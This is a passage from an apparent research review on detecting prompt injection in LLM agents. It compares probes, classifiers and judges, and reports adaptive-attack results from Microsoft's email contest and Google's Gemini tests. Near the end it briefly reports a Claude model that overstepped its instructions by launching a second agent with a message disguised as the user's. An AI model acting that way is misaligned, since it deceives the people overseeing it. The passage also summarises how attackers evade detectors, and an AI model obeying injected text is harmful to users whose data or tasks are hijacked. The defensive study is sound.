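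Ordinary models also develop some internal separation between instructions and data. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) measured the distance between the activations of instructions and user text in Llama 3.1 8B. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, the distance was 0.61 at the start, peaked at about 0.91 in layer 8 and then shrank towards the output. The paper concludes that the model can't maintain the separation up to the layers that control its output. But a probe may still be able to tell the two kinds of text apart where the overall distance is smaller, because it needs only one direction in which they differ.

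### Text that sounds like the user

A model that follows a request in its data may represent the request as coming from the user, or it may represent the source correctly and comply anyway. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tried to tell these cases apart by measuring how a model represents the role of each token: system prompt, user, the model's own reasoning, its answer, or tool output.

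Ye and colleagues trained a linear probe to identify roles using passages of ordinary web text, and put each passage inside all five kinds of role marker. The words were the same in every version, so the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. Real conversations are poor training data for this because user messages also differ from tool outputs in style. For each token, the probe gives five probabilities that add up to 1, and the probability of the user role is called Userness.

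They then tested the probes on 200 real conversations, using four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. When they relabelled the users' messages as tool output, Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, and the probability of the tool role never exceeded 20%. Userness should have fallen to about zero if the markers determined how the models represent roles. The probability of the system role fell steadily the later a token appeared, and extra system markers did not raise it.

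The evidence from Ye and colleagues does not establish their conclusion that the boundary between roles does not exist inside the model. Their probe measures one set of directions, along which style outweighs the markers. A probe trained on user-style text under both labels might still distinguish the two.

To test whether Userness was related to attack success, Ye and colleagues had an agent summarise web pages containing a command to upload a private file. The command was always the same, but the text around it came from 212 templates that described its source in different ways. They measured Userness on the command alone and grouped 1,000 attempts by the result. The attack success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest. Higher Userness also predicted success when they compared only templates that attributed the command to the user.

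In another experiment, the injected text imitated the model's own reasoning. Rewriting it in a different style while keeping its argument cut the attack success rate from 61% to 10%. The average probability of the reasoning role fell from 79% to 29%.

Ye and colleagues controlled the wording, so their experiments provide causal evidence that wording affects success. The evidence that wording works by changing the role the model represents is only correlational. A template might raise Userness and separately make the command more persuasive. Testing this would require changing the activations without changing the text.

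### The Jacobian lens

A role probe can only measure the roles in its training data. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), needs no labelled examples. It converts an activation into a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, immediately or later in the text.

To build the lens for one layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in a token's activation would affect the final layer's activations, both at that token and at later ones. They average these effects over 1,000 prompts, which leaves the effects that hold across many contexts. The result is a matrix J, and the lens reads an activation h as

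word probabilities = softmax( W · norm( J h ) )

Here J h estimates the activation's effect on the final layer, norm rescales this estimate, W is the model's usual last step for scoring every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read suspicious search results, and the lens's readout from intermediate layers identified them as a prompt injection. This illustration doesn't provide a detection rate. The lens also works poorly for concepts that take more than one token to express, and its readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly uninterpretable.

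The calculation uses causal effects averaged over other prompts, so a word's appearance in the readout does not show that the concept influenced the model's response to these search results.

### Signals for successful and failed attacks

Gupta and Tembey compared five internal signals on their 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts. Language models judged 800 of the attacks successful on Qwen3.6-35B and 569 on Gemma-4-26B. The table shows each signal's AUROC for separating successful and failed attacks from the same harmless prompts.

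| Signal | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe (Dong and colleagues) | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe (adapted from Ye and colleagues) | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

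The first three signals were better at detecting successful attacks on both models, and the last two were better at detecting failed ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that PIShield and the lens respond to the model recognising an attack. A blatant injection is easy to recognise and easy to refuse, so this signal can be strongest when the attack fails. But to obey an injection, the model has to use the attacker's text when composing its reply. Attention Tracker measures this almost directly by tracking attention as it moves away from the user's instruction.

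The ranking of detectors changes when failed attacks are excluded. PIShield had the highest AUROC over all the Gemma attacks, at 0.935, but most of those attacks failed. On the attacks that worked, Attention Tracker scored highest at 0.887, followed by the exposure probe at 0.855 and PIShield at 0.821. These figures matter more than the overall score to an operator who mainly wants to prevent harm.

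Differences in the probes' labels do not fully explain the split. The exposure probe and PIShield were both trained on labels that record only whether an injection is present, yet they fall on opposite sides. They differ in their training data and in whether they were designed for agent conversations, and either difference could matter.

The results are also correlational, and successful attacks may differ from failed ones in wording. On Gemma, 234 of the 569 successful attacks (41%) were replacements, all with the same kind of extra text added to make them more effective. A detector could score them highly because of that text. This matters less on Qwen, where only 53 of the 800 successful attacks were replacements and the split was the same.

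The test used single prompts, so the ranking may not hold for agents. Attention Tracker did little better than guessing in Kawasaki and Lee's small test on AgentDojo conversations. Gupta and Tembey's role probe also measured the system role, whereas Ye and colleagues measured Userness in their agent experiment.

A probe can learn to predict directly whether an attack will succeed. Gupta and Tembey describe a related study, *BASIS* by Qin and colleagues (2026), in which a detector's score identified injections with an AUROC of 1.000 but predicted which attacks would work with an AUROC of only 0.707. Probes trained on attack outcomes averaged 0.953.

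Dong and colleagues found eventual success harder to predict than exposure on Qwen3-8B. Their probes for success had AUROCs of 0.825 to 0.891 across the held-out tests, compared with at least 0.959 for exposure. Success may depend on steps the agent has not yet taken when the probe reads its activations.

### Changing behaviour by editing activations

Researchers can test whether an activation affects behaviour by replacing it and letting the model continue, a method called activation patching. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare where a model represents the role of a text with where changing that representation affects the model's actions.

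They first trained probes on prompts that contained the same command in two roles. One version told the model to carry out the command, and the other told it to summarise a note containing the command. They also varied whether the command was in quotation marks. In the hardest test, they reversed the relationship between quotation marks and role, and the probes still had an AUROC of 0.924 on Qwen2.5 7B and 0.918 on Llama 3.1 8B. A classifier that used only features such as length, position and punctuation scored 0.508.

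This is compatible with Ye and colleagues' result, because here the user's wording, rather than a marker, determined the role. A model may represent what the user wants done with a text even if it represents the text's label poorly. The probe may also have learned a simpler distinction, between requests to act and requests to summarise.

Subtracting the average activation for data from the average for commands gives a role direction. Yu and colleagues tested this direction on 100 pairs of unrelated requests, one needing a weather tool and the other a calculator. They copied the last token's activation from the weather request into the calculator request, one layer at a time, and checked whether the model now chose the weather tool.

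They also copied only part of the activation. Suppose, for simplicity, that an activation has two numbers and the first is its value along the role direction. If the calculator request has (0.5, 2) and the weather request has (3, 1), copying only the role part from the weather request into the calculator request gives (3, 2), and copying everything else gives (0.5, 1). The table shows how often each kind of copying changed which tool Qwen2.5 7B chose.

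| Layer | Whole activation copied | Only the role part | Everything except the role part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 12 and 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 100% | 82% | 4% |
| 20 | 100% | 96% | 6% |
| 22 | 100% | 98% | 7% |

Probes could already decode the role in layers where copying the role part of the activations had no effect on the choice. A probe's accuracy at a layer therefore doesn't show that editing that layer will change the model's behaviour.

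The high percentages in later layers are harder to interpret. Both requests were instructions from the user, so they should not have differed in role. If copying the "role" part makes the model call a different tool, that direction must also carry information about which tool to call. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures sensitivity to changes along the direction and does not isolate role.

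For real attacks, they estimated another direction on AgentDojo from the difference between runs where the agent obeyed an injection and runs where it resisted. They then reduced the activation along this direction whenever it exceeded the average for harmless prompts. In 96 runs with Qwen, the attack success rate fell from 84% to 31% when they edited the last token before the agent's action, and to 28% when they edited the injected text. When they edited a random token, the rate was 83%, so the effect depends on where they make the edit.

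The role direction was much less useful against these attacks. In 240 other runs in AgentDojo's Slack application, the direction based on outcomes cut the attack success rate from 34.6% to 21.2%, while the role direction left it almost unchanged. The role direction had worked in a simpler test of tool choice, cutting the rate from 46% to 26%.

Even effective directions failed in some settings. A direction learned from simple tool outputs cut the success of similar attacks from 85% to 15%, but had little effect on attacks in Slack or in an agent's stored memory. Edits to a single token could also lose their effect in longer runs. With these edits at layer 24, attacks succeeded in 25% of runs at the first step, but in 84% of runs that had reached at least a third step. Editing the whole tool output prevented most of this loss.

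Lu and colleagues also found a direction in the activations that changes the model's behaviour. Their probes distinguished answers to the user's question from answers to an injection in an image, video or audio recording. Adding or subtracting the probe's weights at each generated token steered the model towards one instruction or the other, with the strongest effect in layers 8 to 18. Strong enough steering towards the user's instruction stopped the model from completing the injected one at all, but too much also made its answers to the user less accurate.

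These edits are stronger evidence than the probes' accuracy. They show that the direction can influence which instruction the model follows.

*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) similarly took a model that was complying with an attack and replaced its activation with the average from cases where it had resisted. The paper traced the effect to a small set of directions in activation space.

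Yu and colleagues based some directions on whether the agent obeyed and others on the role of the text. Both kinds worked mainly against attacks in the setting where they had been learned. None of these edits proves that an unedited model decides the same way, because a large artificial change can have effects that don't occur in normal use.

### Recognising an injection and following it

Dong and colleagues looked for a gap between what a model represents about an injection and what it does next. They took 634 moments from 852 runs in two of the most difficult AgentDojo settings. At each moment, Qwen3-8B had just read an injection and their exposure probe had flagged it. They then used GPT-5.4 to classify Qwen3-8B's written reasoning and next action.

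| Reasoning and action | Moments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the risk but took a non-defensive action | 298 | 47.0% |
| Did not mention the risk | 196 | 30.9% |
| Recognised the risk and acted safely | 140 | 22.1% |

When the agent recognised the risk and acted safely, the attack went on to fail 92.9% of the time. But many attacks failed without such a response. In runs where the attack failed, the agent responded this way at only 47.8% of the flagged moments.

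The first row is the strongest evidence of a gap, because the agent stated the risk in its own reasoning but did not act on it. The second row is weaker evidence because a probe can flag a tool output for its length or position, although Dong and colleagues describe the exposure signal as latent knowledge. In some of the 196 cases, the model may therefore have represented nothing about an attack that it could have acted on. The classification also covers only one model, and GPT-5.4 was given only the reasoning and action from a single moment.

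### A reminder triggered by the probe

Dong and colleagues tried to close the gap with a reminder. If the exposure probe's score passes 0.5, the software starts the model's reasoning with a few sentences stating that the model has just read untrusted content, must not carry out any task from that content, and will go back to the user's request. The model continues reasoning from there. The reminder stays on for the agent's next three turns.

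The test used 3,408 attacked runs per model from the eight hardest settings in Banking and Travel, and 291 runs without attacks from all four applications. The table compares the triggered reminder with one that appears every time.

| Model | Attack success, no reminder | Attack success, always on | Attack success, triggered | Clean tasks completed, no reminder | Clean tasks completed, always on | Clean tasks completed, triggered |
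|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 3.6% | 2.9% | 65.6% | 54.3% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.7% | 2.3% | 3.2% | 50.7% | 29.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% | 2.7% | 3.0% | 93.8% | 82.6% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.4% | 82.4% | 89.7% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 44.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 66.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.4% | 91.1% | 91.8% |

The reminder itself stops the attacks, since it works about equally well without the probe. Using the probe to trigger the reminder disrupts fewer clean tasks. On Qwen3.5-2B, for example, always including the reminder reduced the share of completed tasks from 51% to 29%, while including it only when the probe triggered it kept the share at 50%. The experiment is therefore causal evidence that the reminder changes behaviour, but it doesn't show that the model itself uses the signal the probe detects.

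A simpler reminder, added to the end of every tool output without using a probe, worked almost as well on two models. It cut the attack success rate to 0.1% on Qwen3.5-27B and to zero on Gemma-4-31B, and the models still completed 89% and 93.5% of clean tasks, respectively. But attacks still succeeded 18.2% of the time on Qwen3-8B and 15.0% of the time on GPT-oss-20B.

A false alarm does less harm here than it would with a detector that blocks the agent, because the agent can still finish its task after a reminder. That matters because Kale and Vishwanath found that this type of probe often flags harmless text at the same threshold.

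The reminder did not always work. In a separate test at five thresholds, the attack succeeded in 108 of 4,260 runs (2.5%) even though the probe had triggered the reminder. In one of these runs, the user wanted a French restaurant in Paris that was open on Sundays. After the reminder, the agent restated the request in its reasoning and identified the right restaurant, but then made a tool call that sent an email to an outside address.

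### What the exposure probes track

Dong and colleagues also tested which descriptions best match their probes' scores. They wrote 128 candidate statements, 96 related to injections and 32 unrelated controls. For each statement, they started the model's reasoning with a question that gave two options, "true" and "false". They recorded the probability the model gave to "true", then repeated the question with the options swapped and averaged the two results.

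A statement scores well if the model's answers rise or fall with the probe's scores and also predict exposure. Let α be the size of the rank correlation between the answers and the probe's scores, ignoring its sign. Let γ be 2 × (AUROC − 0.5), or zero if that is negative, where the AUROC measures how well the answers predict exposure. The explanation score is

B = √(α × γ)

For example, a correlation of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.86 give γ = 0.72 and B = 0.60.

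The statement that a prompt-injection risk was present ranked between 3rd and 87th across the eight models. For Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-27B, the best match was the statement that a tool output contained a directive about how the model should respond. Qwen3-8B's answers about whether such a directive was present predicted exposure on their own, with an AUROC of 0.947. If the probe tracks directives in general, it may also flag helpful ones.

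For Gemma-4-31B, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3, the best match concerned the risk that an injection was influencing the model's next response. Attacks succeeded against these three models in an average of 1.6% of runs, compared with 13.6% for the other five. Dong and colleagues suggest that a model is safer when it connects exposure to an injection with its planned response. Their evidence is a correlation across eight models, which also differ in size and training.

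The explanation scores are correlational too. An accurate exposure probe will partly agree with any other accurate predictor of exposure, even if the two rely on different information. A stricter test would check whether the model's answers correlate with the probe's scores among exposed cases alone, or whether changing the activation associated with a statement changes the probe's score.

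## Do detectors still work when attackers adapt to them?

Detectors usually do worse once attackers can revise their text, but some decline far more than others. In Microsoft's public contest, 60% of the teams that tried one difficult task eventually got past a text classifier, while 17% got past a combination of defences. When Google let an automated attack adapt to one of its defences, its success rate rose from 18% to 82%.

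### Why a fixed set of attacks is not enough

An attacker may have more than a 2% chance of getting past a detector that catches 98% of a benchmark's attacks, because the attacker can keep looking for texts like the ones the detector missed. *AutoPI* (2026), which presents an automated way to test agents, describes results on a fixed set of attacks as robustness to "a frozen distribution".

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports a test of a model's own resistance to injections rather than of a detector. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on injections, then tested it on 1,799 prompts with injections developed against Gemini 2.0. The attack success rate was 92% on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. But when Google ran its automated attacks directly against Gemini 2.5, one reached 94.6% in a calendar task. That figure is for the best attack string in a single scenario,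 so it is not directly comparable with the 18%. Google still concluded that testing only on the fixed set of prompts would have made Gemini 2.5 look more robust than it was.

### Knowledge, attempts and feedback

Researchers running an adaptive test have to state what the attacker knows about the detector, how many attempts the attacker gets, and whether the attacker learns which attempts were flagged. Shire and Kim describe their benchmark as static, meaning that the attacker gets no feedback and doesn't change the attacks. Gupta and Tembey strengthened some of their attacks by checking whether the model obeyed, but their attacker never saw a detector's score. Entrants in Microsoft's contest learned whether the detector had flagged their email. In the most demanding tests, the attacker has the detector and can calculate the score of any text before sending it.

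An attacker who makes more attempts is more likely to get at least one past the detector. For fully independent attempts, *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives this chance as 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the miss rate and N is the number of attempts. The same formula applies to false alarms over many windows of text. With a 2% miss rate, the chance of at least one miss is 18% after 10 attempts, 51% after 35 and 87% after 100.

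Real attempts are not independent. Most detectors give the same email the same score every time, so sending it again achieves nothing, and variations on one idea tend to fail together. Suppose a detector misses 4% of the variations on half of all attack ideas and none on the other half. The average miss rate is still 2%, but an attacker who picks one idea at random and tries 100 variations has only a 49% chance of success. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found this pattern in repeated jailbreak attempts. The chance of success on each request grew as the formula predicts, but the average over requests grew more slowly because some were much harder than others.

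Repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks succeeded less often than independent attempts would have. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes success rates from Anthropic of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63.0% for a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. The formula can also underestimate the attacker's success, because an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next attempt.

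### Microsoft's email contest

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 839 participants sent 461,640 emails to a simulated assistant over two phases. To win a level, a participant had to make the assistant send an email with specified content to a specified address. In the hardest version, the content was a profit forecast that the assistant had to find in another message.

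Entrants knew how each defence worked. After every submission, they learned whether the detector had flagged the email and whether the assistant had called the tool correctly. They did not see the assistant's reply, its system prompt or the exact name of the tool. They faced no penalty for failed attempts.

The detectors were Prompt Shield, Microsoft's own text classifier; TaskTracker, the activation probe that Abdelnabi and Fay had helped build; and a language model acting as a judge. Another defence, spotlighting, marks the emails as data and tells the assistant not to follow instructions in them. Some levels used all the defences at once.

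The table's second column gives the share of teams that eventually solved the hardest version with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. The third averages over all four versions of the task and counts only teams that succeeded. The organisers produced the fourth by later running the detectors on the 25,323 first-phase emails that had made the assistant call the tool. The last column is based on 1,000 real emails from the company Enron.

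| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Submissions before first success | Attacks caught afterwards | Enron emails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 | 60.4% | 0% |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76.1% | 4% |
| Language model as judge | 32% | 506 | 99.4% | 5% |
| Combination | 17% | – | 99.8% | 10% |

The judge caught 99.4% of the attacks, yet almost a third of the teams got past it. Both are possible because a team needed only one success, and because entrants had written most of the attack emails for levels with other defences. The average of 506 submissions is only a rough guide to the effort required. The standard deviation was 948, so a few very persistent teams probably account for much of the average.

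The last two columns may describe different settings, because the organisers chose new thresholds for the classifier and TaskTracker when they reran them. The combinations also differed slightly. The one in the contest included spotlighting, while the one tested afterwards used two versions of TaskTracker.

Entrants had to get past the detector and also make the assistant send exactly the right message. Of about 371,000 emails in the first phase, some 3,000 did both. The assistant called the tool for 19% of the emails that a detector flagged, but for only 4% of the rest. Abdelnabi and colleagues see a trade-off in which wording that avoids detection also makes the attack less effective. This is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates the effect. The unflagged emails include all those sent to the levels that used only spotlighting, which has no detector and is meant to stop the assistant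 from calling the tool. Some entrants also sent harmless emails to see how a detector would react.

For the second phase, the organisers updated the detectors, cleaned the input and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. No team got past the full combination when the model was GPT-4o-mini, although the contest's leaderboard shows three successes against it when the model was the weaker Phi-3. Because the organisers changed several things at once, they cannot say which helped. Fewer people also took part in this phase.

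The second-phase attacks were harder for one detector to catch but easier for another. The original text classifier caught 60.4% of first-phase attacks and 42.5% of second-phase ones, while the original TaskTracker's detection rate rose from 76.1% to 89.6%. An operator who tested only one of them could have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether attackers were getting better.

### Eight defences for Gemini

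Google tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0 in a task where an injection in a calendar event was designed to obtain the user's passport number. It first used three automated methods, Actor Critic, Beam Search and TAP, to develop attacks against the undefended model. It then measured how well these attacks worked against each defence. Finally, it used the same methods to develop new attacks with each defence in place.

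Four of the defences are detectors. One is a perplexity filter, and another is self-reflection, in which Gemini itself judges whether an injection is present. The retrieved-data classifier is a separate model that checks the outside data and Gemini's response, while the user-instruction classifier checks only the user's request and the response. The other four defences change the prompt by adding examples of injections, marking the data (spotlighting), paraphrasing it, or following it with a warning not to reveal private information.

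Each cell gives the attack success rate before and after adaptation. For the detectors, an attack counts as successful only if the detector misses it.

| Defence | Actor Critic | Beam Search | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Perplexity filter | 65% → 75% | 98% → 68% | 99.8% → 62% |
| Self-reflection | 44% → 55% | 21% → 66% | 18% → 26% |
| Retrieved-data classifier | 68% → 5% | 0.4% → 15% | 38% → 11% |
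| User-instruction classifier | 0.2% → 0% | 0.4% → 0.4% | 0.4% → 3% |
| Examples of injections | 46% → 60% | 34% → 67% | 68% → 98% |
| Spotlighting | 18% → 82% | 13% → 65% | 75% → 82% |
| Paraphrasing | 53% → 31% | 18% → 5% | 77% → 95% |
| Warning | 6% → 8% | 0.2% → 0% | 1% → 11% |

The adapted attack did at least as well as the original in 16 of the 24 comparisons. It did worse in the other eight, even though the attacker had more information. Google suspects that some defences give the search a poor signal to follow without making the model any safer. A real attacker would use whichever version worked better, so the higher number in each cell is the relevant one. By that measure, the retrieved-data classifier let through up to 68% of attacks, not 15%. In earlier tests on Gemini 1.5, it also flagged 31% to 82% of harmless emails, depending on the model.

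The user-instruction classifier was the strongest defence, limiting attacks to a success rate of at most 3%. It never receives the outside data, so an attacker can influence it only through Gemini's response. But the test task suited it well, because a user who asks for a summary of a meeting clearly does not want a passport number added to the event. Google expects the classifier to have trouble when the attacker's goal resembles the user's, such as when the user asks to forward some emails and the injection changes the recipient. Google did not measure how often this classifier blocks legitimate actions.

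### Probes under adaptive attack

Dong and colleagues tested their exposure probes against two kinds of modified attack, on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-31B. In the first, another language model repeatedly rewrote the injected tool output, and the researchers collected 500 runs per model in which the agent carried out the attack. The probes had AUROCs of 0.999 for Qwen and 0.992 for Gemma. In the second, the researchers added a sentence asking the model to suppress its awareness of the injection, and the AUROCs were 1.000 for Qwen and 0.956 for Gemma.

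Neither attack really tested evasion, because Dong and colleagues did not optimise the text to lower the probe's score. The rewriting model was set up only to make the agent obey. All four AUROCs are higher than the same models' AUROCs on ordinary attacks in the strictest test (0.976 and 0.951). Dong and colleagues also chose the best layer for each result after seeing the scores. For Gemma, that was layer 7, but layer 53 had been the best on ordinary attacks, so an operator already using layer 53 might have seen a lower AUROC.

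In the rewriting test, the harmless cases were other moments in the same successful runs, so the probes could again have used position and length as cues, the problem Kale and Vishwanath identified. Rewriting an injection does little to remove those cues. The results still show that rewording an attack to make it more persuasive does not necessarily hide it from a probe.

A probe can catch far fewer attacks when researchers optimise them against it. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, a probe on Qwen3-4B caught every ordinary injection at a 5% false-positive rate, but only 48% of attacks optimised to lower its score. ProtectAI's text classifier, which the attacks did not target, caught 62.5% of the ordinary attacks and 60% of the optimised ones. The paper therefore recommends the probe as an additional signal, not as a defence on its own.

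Attention Tracker missed many attacks even before attackers adapted to it. Google tested it on the open model Gemma 2 9B, using attacks from two of Google's automated methods. With a threshold that flagged 10% of harmless emails, it missed 13% of the Beam Search attacks and 31% of the more readable Actor Critic ones. Narisetty and colleagues cite another study in which it missed 69% of the attacks on one benchmark, and all of them once attackers adapted.

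### Unreliable alone, useful in combination

Researchers who tried to break published defences have mostly succeeded. Narisetty and colleagues report that the attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences tested, and that known-answer detection was among the defences that failed. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues got past each of the eight defences it tested more than half the time. Not all of the defences in these two studies were detectors.

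Narisetty and colleagues argue that no amount of training or filtering can guarantee that a model will refuse an injection, because models do not reliably separate instructions from data. They do not claim that such defences always fail or are useless as one layer among several.

Some researchers prefer fixed rules outside the model that limit which tool calls an agent may make. One such system, Progent, reduced attack success on the AgentDojo benchmark from 25.8% to 4.2%, and a hand-written adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. But this test used one small model and one type of adaptive attack, so it is weak evidence that the rules withstand a determined attacker.

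The case for detection rests mainly on combining detectors. *Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that detectors relying on unrelated signals are harder to evade together, because a single text has to get past all of them. The contest results fit this argument, as does the attack that halved the probe's detection rate but barely affected the text classifier. Detectors can also be used alongside other defenses. Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 cut the success rate of adapted TAP attacks from 94.6% to 6.2%, compared with 10.8% for Gemini 2.0 with the warning. However, the contest's combined detectors flagged 10% of the Enron emails, twice as many as the judge alone, and 17% of teams still beat the combination in the hardest task.

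There is less evidence that detectors make attacks expensive. Google estimated that a highly successful attack on the undefended Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10 to develop, and its defences did not consistently increase the number of queries needed. TAP's best attack took 4,320 queries without a defence and 1,080 with spotlighting, though the attack on spotlighting was somewhat less successful.

In these tests, however, attackers could fail as often as they liked. If a deployed detector misses 2% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker would trigger an average of 49 alarms before the first miss. An operator who investigates alarms or blocks repeat senders could stop many attackers before then. The operator loses much of this advantage if the attacker can practise in private, as anyone can with an openly available detector such as Prompt Guard 2.

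## What do detectors add in deployed systems?

Companies combine detectors with other defences, so a product's low attack success rate doesn't show how much the detector contributed. The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic, which has tested its Claude models with and without detectors. In those tests, the safeguards stopped from almost none to nearly all of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, depending on the model, the task and the attacker.

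### Checking what comes in and what goes out

An operator can check text before the agent acts on it and check the agent's actions before the software carries them out. For incoming text, Kale and Vishwanath propose a two-stage design. A filter that takes little compute, such as a probe or a small classifier, scores every tool output. A slower, more accurate detector, such as a language model acting as a judge, examines only what the filter flags.

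Suppose the filter catches 95% of injections and flags 5% of harmless outputs. The second detector recognises 98% of the injections it receives and mistakes 2% of the harmless outputs it receives for injections. The table shows the results for a million tool outputs, 10,000 of which contain an injection.

| Arrangement | Injections caught | False alarms | Slow checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 9,500 | 49,500 | 0 |
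| Slow detector on everything | 9,800 | 19,800 | 1,000,000 |
| Filter, then slow detector | 9,310 | 990 | 59,000 |

The combination misses more injections than either detector alone, because it catches an injection only when both detectors flag it. But about 90% of its final alarms are correct, and the slow detector runs on only 6% of the outputs. These figures hold only if the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, and a harmless sentence that looks like a command may well trigger both. If the slow detector wrongly confirmed 20% of the harmless outputs it received, there would be 9,900 false alarms instead of 990.

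The action check comes last. In the example, 690 injections reach the agent without triggering an alarm. If the agent obeys 10% of them and the action check blocks 90% of the resulting tool calls, about seven attacks succeed.

Anthropic describes a similar arrangement in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026), the safety testing report released with the model. In many of its products, detectors that Anthropic calls prompt injection probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them. In the coding agent Claude Code, the default permission setting, auto mode, adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. Anthropic points out that an attack has to defeat both layers. However, an injection designed to look like part of the user's task could get past both, so an operator can't multiply their miss rates to estimate how often attacks will succeed.

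An action check can work without recognising an injection, because some actions are suspicious whatever caused them. While monitoring its internal use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model itself overstepped its instructions. In one, the model started a second agent with a message written as if by the user, and auto mode blocked the command. Google's user-instruction classifier, its strongest defence for Gemini, also works without using the outside data as input.

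A check on an agent's actions can't stop an attack that only changes the agent's answer. For example, hidden text in a résumé can lead a screening agent to give a high rating without calling any dangerous tool. Only a check on the incoming text or on the quality of the answer could catch this.

### What happens after a flag

When a detector flags a tool output, the simplest response is to discard the whole output, but the agent may need the rest of it, as it often did in the AgentDyn tests. PromptArmor deletes only the injected words. This requires finding where the injection begins and ends, which a single score for the whole output doesn't show.

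The software can also pass the text on with a warning, as Dong and colleagues do with a reminder triggered by a probe. A false alarm then does little harm, but the agent still reads the injection and may follow it.

Asking the user works best when flags are rare. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 7% of harmless tasks that involve seven outputs. Users who are asked often may start approving without reading. Some agents, such as the one that sorted Cline's bug reports, have no user to ask.

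Another option is to hand the request to a different model. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a request to Fable 5.1 for dangerous cybersecurity or biology content, an older Claude model answers instead. This fallback is not a defence against prompt injection, but it strongly affected Anthropic's injection tests because the older model was sometimes easier to hijack.

### The Gray Swan benchmark

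Anthropic's most prominent prompt injection figure for Fable 5.1 is an attack success rate of 1.0% within 15 attempts. It comes from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests to attack AI models. Gray Swan's partners were AI developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Gray Swan removed duplicates from the attacks in its contests and selected 1,804 that tended to work on more than one model. The 37 scenarios cover coding, other tool use, and computer use, in which the agent operates a graphical interface. In each, the attacker tries to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making an unintended payment.

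The table shows the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 mostly reflects the model's own resistance to injections. Better detection played no part, because Gray Swan ran these tests without Anthropic's injection probes. The fallback to an older model, which applied to 23% of Fable 5.1's runs, had little effect here. Attacks succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs that the older model handled and in four of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled itself.

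Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant of the other companies' models, with an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan reached these models through their public interfaces, which may include extra safeguards, so the results may not reflect the models alone. Any such safeguards would have made the competitors look more resistant. Anthropic also leaves out models that contestants had targeted directly, because attacks tailored to a model make it look weaker.

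Fable 5.1's remaining weakness was mostly in computer use, where attacks succeeded in 4.1% of cases within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% in coding and none with other tools. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, has the same weak point.

Scores from different editions of the benchmark are not comparable. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts as 2.0%, while the later Fable 5.1 card gives 4.8%. Between the two publications, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reported results and began to include fallbacks.

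### Coding agents with and without probes

Anthropic uses both a fixed collection of attacks and Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its interactions with a model. For the coding tests, Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against newer ones in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario.

In these tests, Anthropic changed only whether the probes were on, so the difference between the two success rates measures what the probes add. The table shows results for a stronger version of Shade, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks. "Thinking" means the model writes out its reasoning before it acts.

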